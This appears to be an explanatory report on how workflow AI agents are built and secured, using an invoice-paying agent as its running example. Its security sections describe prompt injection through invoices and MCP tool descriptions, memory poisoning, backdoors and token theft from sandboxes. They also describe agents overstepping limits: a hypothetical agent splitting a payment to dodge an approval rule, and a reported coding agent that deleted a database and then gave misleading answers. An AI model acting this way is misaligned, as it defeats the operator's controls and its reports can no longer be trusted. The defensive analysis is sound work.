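# Workflow AI agents: how they are built, and how their models, data, tools and actions are secured

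## What a workflow agent is made of and what it depends on

A workflow agent is a system in which a language model carries out a multi-step task by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Companies use these agents to answer customers, fix software and process paperwork, all of which involve reading something, looking up related information and then acting. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names customer support and programming as two particularly promising uses. An agent depends on many components, most of which come from outside the team that builds it. Because the agent can act, a fault in one component may delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account, whereas the same fault in a chatbot would produce a bad answer.

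### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes how likely each possible token is, then the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces sentences. A trained model is made up of learned numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so any information specific to the current task must be in the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output.

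A model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. The harness carries out these actions. It is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs tools and controls when the agent stops. A tool is a function the harness can run at the model's request, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The harness lists each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the context. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This cycle, called the agent loop, usually ends when the task is complete, though Anthropic notes that developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, and that an agent can pause along the way for a person's judgement.

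An agent consists of little more than these parts, and their design can change its behaviour even when the model stays the same. While building an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with relative file paths once the agent had moved out of its starting folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

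People use the word "agent" differently. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide of the same title, that some people use it for any model with tools, which never felt right to him. Anthropic distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by what sets the order of the steps. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order and the model fills in each step, while in an agent the model picks each step based on the result of the last. Fixed workflows are more predictable. Agents suit tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance, but they cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that does the job.

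### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives several hundred supplier invoices a month by email and sets up an agent to handle them. Its standing instructions are to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order and lists the bank account in the supplier record, and to ask the finance staff about anything else. It needs a manager's approval for any payment above €10,000.

A furniture supplier emails an invoice for 40 chairs at €150 each, €6,000 in all. The harness puts the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into the context. The model calls a tool to read the attachment, and the harness extracts the text and returns it. The model then looks up the purchase order cited on the invoice, which also lists 40 chairs at €150 each. Next it looks up the supplier record, where the account number matches the one on the invoice. It then calls the payment tool to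 schedule €6,000 for the due date, and the harness passes the request to the payment system under the company's credentials. After these four tool calls, the model writes a line for the accounts and stops.

A fixed workflow could do all of this. The agent is worth having for unusual invoices, such as one that bills 38 chairs when the order was for 40. A fixed workflow would probably hand the mismatch to a person. The agent might search the mailbox, find a message about two chairs damaged in delivery, and pay for 38, even though nobody programmed a step to check for damaged chairs. But because the agent chooses its own steps, anything in the mailbox can have some influence on what it does next. A misleading invoice can't add a step to a fixed workflow, though it can still supply a wrong number that the code passes along.

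Even this modest agent has eight kinds of dependency.

| Dependency | What it is in the invoice agent | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The part that reads the invoice and picks the next step | An AI company that hosts the model, or a developer that offers the weights for download |
| Training data | The text and examples that shaped the weights | Countless authors of public text, and the model's developer |
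| Retrieved documents | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier records, the payment policy | Suppliers and the company's own staff |
| Memory | Notes from earlier runs, for instance that one supplier always bills in two parts | The agent, out of what it has read |
| Tools | Functions that read mail, look up orders and schedule payments | The company, its software vendors, or strangers |
| Skills | An installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for example on handling foreign tax invoices | Vendors, hobbyists, the company |
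| Packages | Code libraries, such as the one that extracts text from a PDF | Commercial and volunteer programmers |
| Credentials | The mailbox login and the key to the payment system | The company, its bank and its software vendors |

An agent's supply chain consists of the components that others make and the routes by which they reach the system. Many components come from a registry, a public site where anyone can download models, packages, tools or skills. Tools may also come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Developers of ordinary software mostly assemble its supply chain before release. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), a board director of the security project at the non-profit OWASP, points out that agents load third-party tools and prompts while they run and trust them without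 much verification.

These dependencies affect the agent in different ways. Training data and weights determine how the model responds to what it reads. Packages, and the scripts inside skills, run as code. Credentials determine what the mailbox and the payment system will accept. Everything else supplies only text, but text can also do harm in an agent. This text includes the invoice, the purchase order, the memory note, the description of a tool, the result it returns, and the written part of a skill.

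### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models have no equivalent of the defence that protects databases from SQL injection. In that attack, somebody enters a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, where a program expects a name or an address. The program pastes the fragment into its query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the data apart, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that inside a language model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

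The invoice agent's model therefore receives the company's standing instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens. Harnesses put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than text returned by a tool. The training helps models tend to do this, but no mechanism enforces it. So the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent attacks of this kind the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

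New text in an agent's context changes which output the model is most likely to produce. That output may be a tool request, which the harness runs with the company's credentials. A supplier with no access to the payment system can therefore affect what the agent requests from that system by sending an invoice. The plainest case is prompt injection, in which the model takes text in the material it reads as an instruction, although nobody entitled to instruct it wrote that text. The material can be something other than a document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any of the tools.

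Text can also do harm without containing instructions. If somebody plants a false account number in the supplier record, the invoice agent may follow its instructions correctly and still pay a thief. Planting material in training data or stored documents to change how a system behaves is called data poisoning. Screening for suspicious commands will not catch a false fact. Sotiropoulos describes a hypothetical case much like the invoice agent's, in which a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's checks, the assistant reports that a supplier payment meets the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. The assistant doesn't need the power to make payments, because a person with that power relies on its report.

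Still, how much harm a bad document can do depends heavily on the tools and credentials available to the model. A forged invoice can do much less damage if the agent can pay only accounts already in the supplier record. OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which roughly means having more power to act than the task requires. OWASP moved this entry from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, according to *The hardest AI security problems …* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the news site The Next Web.

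### Error, attack and uninstructed action

If €6,000 goes to the wrong account, what the company should repair depends on the cause, which the ledger does not show.

The model may have misread a digit or matched the invoice to the wrong supplier. This is an honest error, meaning that nobody planted it and the agent did not override any limit. An outsider may also have caused the payment through hidden text in the invoice, a poisoned record or a tampered component, such as a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The remaining possibility is that the agent took a step that neither the company nor an attacker had directed, and that crossed a limit the company had set. For example, given a genuine invoice for €14,000 and no manager available, the agent might schedule two payments of €7,000, which would pay the supplier the right amount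 but get round the €10,000 approval rule.

US agencies make similar distinctions, under the government's current term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a meeting of more than 400 people in May. Its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks that target AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a set of ten voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which uses a stricter definition. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorized financial transactions, that compromise the operator's policies, controls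 or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action.

Under the last part of that definition, the agencies count an action that results from prompt injection, or from a model that somebody intentionally backdoored, as *instructed*. Someone asked for the payment, even though the company did not, so the agencies do not treat the injection or the backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is sensible because investigators need to find out who planted the text and how it got in after an injection, whereas after an uninstructed action they need to examine the model, its task description and its limits. However, an investigator who has the payment record but not the text the model read may be unable to tell which of the two occurred.

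The line between a control incident and an honest error is less clear. A misread digit is also uninstructed in the everyday sense, but it becomes a control incident only if it is significant and compromises a policy or control. Because the agencies include implicit policies, people can disagree about which errors qualify. Sotiropoulos recounts a case near this line, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The deletion might be classed as a serious error. The misleading answers are harder to explain that way, though they do not establish that the agent intended to deceive.

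### Two public ways of sorting the risks

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The list is separate from the one for language-model applications and sorts risks by what goes wrong in a working agent, such as somebody diverting its goal or the agent misusing a legitimate tool. The entries draw on experience, but the evidence behind them is uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, links six of the ten to a named incident or exploit, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out internal data. The post gives no named case for messages forged between agents or for failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

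The entries also overlap. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to misuse its payment tool, and a clerk approves the payment because the agent's summary sounds confident, at least three entries apply. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, but it would be a nuisance in incident statistics, because two companies could file the same event under different headings.

NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The new draft concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary of the earlier edition, the attacker's goal is to violate a system's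 availability, integrity or privacy. Two attacks can share a goal and differ in almost every other respect. For example, an attacker could corrupt a payment decision by sending a forged invoice to an agent in use, which requires only an email address, or by poisoning the training data before the company has chosen its model, which requires access to that data.

The NIST draft classifies attacks, so the misread digit and the split payment have no obvious place in it. OWASP's list is somewhat broader because it includes cascading failures, which can start from a simple fault. Its last entry, "rogue agents", covers both agents that drift from their purpose and agents corrupted by repeated injections or compromised components. NIST, NSA and CISA separate these two, treating the first as uninstructed action and the second as instructed action. Anyone comparing counts of "rogue" behaviour from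 different sources should check which definition each source uses.

Chu argues that taxonomies that sort by type of attack don't show a designer where to put a defence. Two attacks may both count as "adversarial inputs" even though one must be fixed in the model and the other in how memory is managed. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up through memory and tools to the wider ecosystem and governance, and also classifies attacks by how long they take to become apparent. Chu sorted 116 papers this way and found that research concentrates on the model and prompt injection. Slow or delayed attacks on the top three layers, which include the supply chain, account for only 6.3% of the assignments. One person did the sorting, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

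Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The control may still limit the damage. For example, a cap on payments limits how much money can be lost to a poisoned memory note, even though it cannot detect the note.

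## How models, tools and steps are joined into a workflow

The core of the harness takes about twenty lines of code for a task as short as paying one invoice. Most of the engineering goes into agents that work for hours or use other companies' tools.

### The agent loop in code

In pseudocode, the loop for the invoice agent looks like this:

```
context = standing instructions + tool definitions + supplier's email

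repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(context)                  # call the model
    add output to context

    if output has no tool request:           # the task is finished
        file the output and stop

    request = parse(output)                  # which tool, which inputs

    if request is malformed or forbidden:    # check the request
        result = error message
    else if request needs approval and a manager refuses:
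        result = "refused by manager"
    else:
        result = run(request)                # run the tool

    add result to context

pass the invoice to the finance staff        # round limit reached
```

An ordinary invoice takes five rounds, four with a tool call and one for the closing note, so a limit of 20 leaves room for unusual invoices. If the model leaves out a required input, the harness returns an error message as the result, and the model can correct the request in the next round.

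The check is where ordinary code can enforce a rule. When the €10,000 approval limit is in the check as well as in the standing instructions, no larger payment can run without a manager's approval. To catch an invoice split into smaller payments, the check needs to add up all the payments for each invoice.

The harness might give the model this definition of the payment tool:

```
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
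  "description": "Schedule one payment for an invoice that matches
                  a purchase order. Pays the account in the supplier record.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id":    {"type": "string"},
      "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
      "amount_eur":     {"type": "number"},
      "due_date":       {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
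    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_number", "amount_eur", "due_date"]
  }
}
```

The harness uses the input schema to reject a request with a missing field, or with a word where a number belongs. The payment tool's schema has no field for a bank account, because the tool looks the account up in the supplier record. The model therefore cannot pass on a forged account number from an invoice, although a falsified supplier record would still send the payment to the wrong account.

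After checking the furniture supplier's invoice, the model would produce a request like this:

```
{
  "id": "call_4",
  "name": "schedule_payment",
  "input": {
    "supplier_id": "S-0412",
    "invoice_number": "2026-1187",
    "amount_eur": 6000,
    "due_date": "2026-12-30"
  }
}
```

The harness returns the outcome under the same id, so that the model can match results to requests when it makes several at once.

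Small changes to a tool's definition can change how well an agent works. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends specific field names, such as "user_id" instead of "user", and tools that search rather than list everything, since the model has to read every token a tool returns. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results until engineers improved the tool's description. Anthropic also had an agent try a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

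### Five ways to arrange model calls

Anthropic's December 2024 guide describes five patterns for combining model calls. Developers can use these patterns instead of an agent or inside one.

Prompt chaining splits a task into a fixed series of model calls, each of which works on the previous output. For an invoice, one call could extract the order number and the amounts, ordinary code could check that the lines add up to the total, and a second call could draft the accounting entry. Each call handles a simpler task, which tends to raise accuracy, but running the calls in sequence takes longer. The pattern fits tasks that divide cleanly into the same steps every time.

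Routing sorts each input and sends it to a specialised prompt. Invoices, credit notes and payment reminders need different handling, and instructions tuned for one can worsen the results for another. Routing can also save money by sending easy cases to a cheaper model. It depends on accurate sorting, because a credit note handled as an invoice could lead to a payment in the wrong direction.

Parallel calls run at the same time, and code combines the results. The calls can divide the work, so that one checks the tax treatment, for example, while another looks for signs of fraud. They can also vote on the same question. If three calls check whether an invoice looks genuine, the code might hold the payment when any one of them flags it, which catches more forgeries but delays payment to more honest suppliers. The company pays for every call, and three calls to the same model may all make the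 same mistake. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses, advises against the pattern when there is no clear way to resolve contradictory results.

In the orchestrator and workers pattern, one model breaks up the task, sends the parts to other model calls and combines their results. It suits tasks whose parts aren't known in advance, such as finding out why spending on furniture doubled in a year.

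The evaluator and optimiser pattern uses one model call to write a draft and another to criticise it, repeating until the draft is good enough. It works for tasks where the criteria are clear and criticism improves the draft, such as writing a letter to dispute a supplier's charges. It would be wasteful for comparing an invoice total with a purchase order, which code can do exactly.

The best figures on token costs are for orchestrators. Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directed workers running Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. In Anthropic's usage data, agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's guide for businesses instead puts the difference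 between multi-agent systems and single agents at 10 to 15 times, without explaining the discrepancy.

Much of the benefit may come from the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show that several agents would beat a single agent with the same token budget. Early versions of the system started as many as 50 workers for simple queries, until engineers added rules to the prompt about how much effort to use. For example, finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.

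Anthropic considers the pattern a poor fit for work whose parts depend heavily on one another, and paying an invoice is that kind of work. In its guide for businesses, the company recommends starting with a single agent or a sequential workflow for financial transactions, because auditors may need to know exactly why the system made a decision.

### Removing parts as models improve

Anthropic's later guidance extends its advice to keep designs simple: developers should also take parts out when a new model no longer needs them.

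In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness that built whole applications from a short prompt. A planner expanded the prompt into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. The engineer asked both this harness and a single agent for a program for making retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls, while the harness produced a game the engineer could play. This was one prompt, judged by the person who designed the harness, so it is weak evidence of how often the extra cost is worthwhile.

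The harness had a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. At first, the evaluator was lenient too. It would identify a real fault, then find reasons to approve the program anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the generator built one feature at a time and the evaluator checked each one. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work by feature, and the generator ran coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator then ran only after the generator had finished, and it still found missing functions. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious programs without it. An earlier attempt to cut many parts at once had made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so the engineer removed parts one at a time.

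A company that changes its model should therefore test the harness again, but controls that limit harm need a different test. The approval rule for large payments protects against fraud and overreach as well as the model's mistakes, so better performance on ordinary invoices is not enough reason to remove it.

### Connecting tools through the Model Context Protocol

Connecting a tool to a harness requires code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a software vendor write that code once, as an MCP server, for every agent that follows the standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly.

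The protocol defines three parts. The host is the application in which the agent runs, including its harness. The client is the component of the host that exchanges messages with a server, and the server is the program that offers the tools.

Suppose the invoice company's accounting vendor runs an MCP server for purchase orders. The client first sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which the harness adds to the context. When the model outputs a request to look up an order, the harness checks it, and the client sends a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and inputs. The server returns the order, and the harness adds it to the context. The model never contacts the server directly, so the host can refuse any call. A malicious server can still mislead the model through tool descriptions or results.

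The protocol's designers originally built it for a single application talking to a server program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project. Companies later ran servers over the internet, often as many identical copies that shared the traffic. This was awkward because a client first had to open a session through an exchange of messages called the handshake. Every later request carried the session's identifier and had to reach the copy that had issued it, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions.

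The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can still check a server's capabilities in advance with a separate "server/discover" request, but does not have to. Requests sent over the web also include the method and tool names in their headers, so a company's gateway can block or limit calls without reading the whole message. The revision also tightened the authorization rules.

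Some tools still need to keep information between calls. Under the new version, a server can return an explicit handle, an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The invoice agent might call a tool that creates a payment batch, receive the identifier "B-77", and include it each time it adds a payment. The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate argues that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But the model can also copy the wrong handle or pick one up from a document, so the server has to check that the caller is allowed to use that batch.

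A server sometimes needs input from a person during a call. It used to send its question over a connection that both sides held open. Now it returns the question in a result marked "input_required", and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A payment server could use this method to request confirmation of a €14,000 transfer, and any copy of the server could handle the reply. Servers may send questions only while processing a client's request, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started.

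An optional extension named Tasks handles long jobs. For example, a bank might need hours to process a batch of payments. Its server can immediately return a task handle, which the client can use to check progress at intervals, supply further input or cancel the job. The server determines which calls to treat as tasks. The developers removed the request type for listing all tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the right client's tasks.

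The new rules in the Model Context Protocol changelog require a client whose connection breaks during a call to send the call again as a new request. Tool developers therefore have to account for repeated calls. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but a payment tool needs to recognise an invoice number it has already handled, or it may pay the supplier twice.

### How skills differ from tools

A tool lets an agent do something, while a skill contains instructions for doing it. Agents find and load skills when they need them, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025.

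A skill for foreign tax invoices might contain a main file named SKILL.md, a second document on sales within the European Union, and a script that checks the format of tax numbers. At the start of a run, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the context. If an invoice arrives from Portugal, the model can load the main file, then open the second document or run the script if that file refers to them. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* calls this staged loading "progressive disclosure". A company can therefore install many long skills without filling the context with instructions irrelevant to the current invoice.

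A tool has a fixed list of inputs that the harness can check, while the written part of a skill is free text that the model interprets. A skill also doesn't grant access to anything. To run the tax script, the agent needs a tool that executes code, and the script can then access whatever that tool can.

In *Building an internal agent*, the engineering blogger lethain says he first doubted that skills added anything to prompts and tools, but later built them into Imprint's in-house agent framework. He says they reduce unnecessary or conflicting material in the context. Skills are also easy to write, and Anthropic says product managers and analysts already write them. Its guide for businesses suggests trying a single agent with suitable skills before building a multi-agent system. For the invoice company, a tax skill would be cheaper than a separate tax agent and would leave only one decision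 record to audit.

### Keeping long tasks within the context

The context grows with every round of the loop because the harness keeps adding outputs and results. Each model has a maximum context size, called the context window, but its recall tends to get worse well before the window is full. Developers call this decline context rot.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) measured how the context grew in a research agent that read eight synthetic review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, took notes and wrote a comparison. By the fifth and last round, the context held 335,279 tokens, 96% of them text from the articles. The agent had already taken notes on nearly all of this text. The run fitted within a window of one million tokens. With a window of 200,000, the limit on earlier models, it would have stopped after the third round, when the model had read only half the articles.

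Anthropic's programming interface offers three remedies, which He compares. Compaction replaces the conversation so far with a summary, by default once the context reaches 150,000 tokens. It works on every kind of content but loses detail. Tool-result clearing removes only old results and leaves a short placeholder, so the model can see that it made the call and can repeat it. By default it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. With memory, the model writes notes to files outside the context and reads them back later, even in another session.

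Clearing would suit most of what the invoice agent reads, since the agent can reopen an attachment or look up an order again. Compaction is riskier because a summary could omit a manager's instruction to query every bill from one supplier. A summary also merges the company's instructions with the supplier's text, so it may no longer show which statements came from whom. The company can avoid much of this risk by starting each invoice with an empty context.

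A harness can also clear the context partway through a long task and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic adopted these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to finish work too early as it approached its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets.

### Separating the log, the harness and the sandbox

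In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani writes that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. He thinks most of what Anthropic and Google sell is the work of making such an agent recoverable, secure and observable at scale. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, is one example.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, divides an agent into three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the system can add entries to it but can't change existing ones. The harness runs the loop. The sandbox is the isolated environment in which Claude runs code and edits files. Anthropic first put all three in one container, a package of software that runs in isolation from others on the same machine.

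This caused several problems. When a container failed, the session was lost. When one stopped responding, engineers could not tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped messages or the container had gone offline. They could find out by opening a command line inside the container, but the container often held customers' data, so in practice they could not debug it. The harness was also built to work only with files in its own container, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

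The most serious problem was that code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens, the digital keys to other services. An attacker only needed a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

Anthropic separated the harness, the sandbox and the session log. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a retry in a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event. The log also makes context management less risky, because the harness can retrieve earlier events that a summary left out.

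The credentials cannot be accessed from the sandbox. For code repositories, the system uses the token while setting up the sandbox and configures the connection so that the agent never handles the token. For tools on MCP servers, the tokens are stored in a separate vault. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which fetches the right token and makes the call. Hidden text in an invoice therefore could not make the agent reveal the payment system's token. It could still lead the agent to request a payment, and the proxy would supply the token for any request the session allows.

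The split also made the service respond faster. Every session used to wait for a container to start, even if the agent never ran code, but after the change the model could begin at once. The median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Anthropic gives no times in seconds, and the figures cover only the start of a response, so they don't show how much sooner a long task finishes.

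Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns*, part of the cloud company's developer documentation, shows how to program the patterns from Anthropic's 2024 guide. Its example of prompt chaining calls an OpenAI model, so the pattern does not depend on Claude. The examples run in Durable Objects, Cloudflare's small server programs with their own permanent storage. The developer writes the sequence of steps, and the same object holds both the program and its saved state. In Managed Agents, by contrast, Anthropic supplies the loop and keeps the log separate from it.

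Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes two less complete alternatives to Managed Agents. Developers can call the model directly and write their own loop, or use the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit containing the harness from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Managed Agents runs the harness on Anthropic's servers, though customers can keep the sandbox on their own. Anthropic updates the hosted harness as its models change, which saves customers maintenance but means the invoice agent's behaviour could change without any change by the company using it. The harness is therefore part of that company's supply chain.

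## How errors build up over many steps and how workflows recover

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail many tasks. The €6,000 furniture invoice needed only four tool calls, but the invoice that bills 38 chairs against an order for 40 might take 12 steps, from reading the email to recording the payment.

### The chance that every step succeeds

Let p be the chance that a step succeeds. Assume that p is the same for every step, that no step affects another, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n. For the 12-step run:

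```
0.99^12 ≈ 0.89
0.95^12 ≈ 0.54
```

If each step is right 99% of the time, a company with 400 such invoices a month would get about 45 of them wrong. To get 99% of the invoices right, it would need each step to be right about 99.92% of the time, or roughly one error in 1,200 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula also gives the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that barely shows on a single-step test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same probability.

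Checking helps a great deal. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors in a 95% step and allows one retry:

```
right at the first attempt                0.95
wrong, caught, then right on the retry    0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038
step ends right                           0.95 + 0.038 = 0.988
all 12 steps end right                    0.988^12 ≈ 0.87
```

Most of the remaining failures are errors the checker missed. More retries would barely help, since even unlimited retries would raise the run's chance of success to only 0.88. A checker that caught 95% of errors would raise it to 0.94 with a single retry. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work, that each retry has an independent 95% chance of success, and that repeating a step does no harm. The last assumption is false for payments unless the payment tool is designed to handle repeated requests safely.

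### Where independence fails

Steps in a real run affect one another. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record, it may carry out every later comparison correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Invoices also differ in difficulty. Suppose half are clean files that the agent always processes correctly, and half are blurred scans on which it gets 90% of the steps right. The agent still averages 95% per step, but 64% of the runs succeed instead of 54%, because the errors are concentrated in the scans. This also makes retries less useful, since a second attempt at a blurred scan is likely to fail too.

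A third problem is that the model's earlier mistakes stay in its context. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

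Part of the decline came from the growing length of the context. To separate this from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers contained wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were less affected by the length, but not by the errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. This may be because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

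"Thinking" models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do more in one answer. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one answer, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning managed six at most. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than most office work, so the ranking matters less than the benefit of thinking. For models that don't think, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but a prompt to verify each answer did not fully eliminate it. This is another reason to start each invoice with an empty context. It also suggests that after a failed step, the harness should go back to the last correct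 state instead of keeping failed attempts in the context.

### Voting on a million small steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a long task into very small steps without changing the model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without thinking, for each move, and gave each call only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

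If there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row would be practically zero. The same formula lifts the 12-step invoice run from 54% to 99.8%, at a cost of about 3.3 model calls a step.

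An accounts department should not expect 99.8%, because voting removes only the errors on which the votes differ. If a 6 in a scan looks like an 8, all three calls may read it as an 8. Even in the puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if the errors were independent.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the winning strategy in the prompt. Every step was of the same kind and had one right answer, which code could compare exactly. They could measure the error rate beforehand because an ordinary program can list every correct move, and no move had any effect outside the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real tasks can be divided into such small steps. Step size also matters. When Sinha and colleagues used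 majority voting on longer answers, it only marginally increased the length of task that models could complete.

### Consistency from one run to the next

Most benchmarks report an average over single attempts, so agents that behave very differently can get the same score. For example, two agents might each handle 80 out of 100 invoices correctly on average. The first always succeeds on the same 80 and fails on the other 20, so the company can learn which ones to give to its staff. The second has an 80% chance of handling each invoice correctly, and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong.

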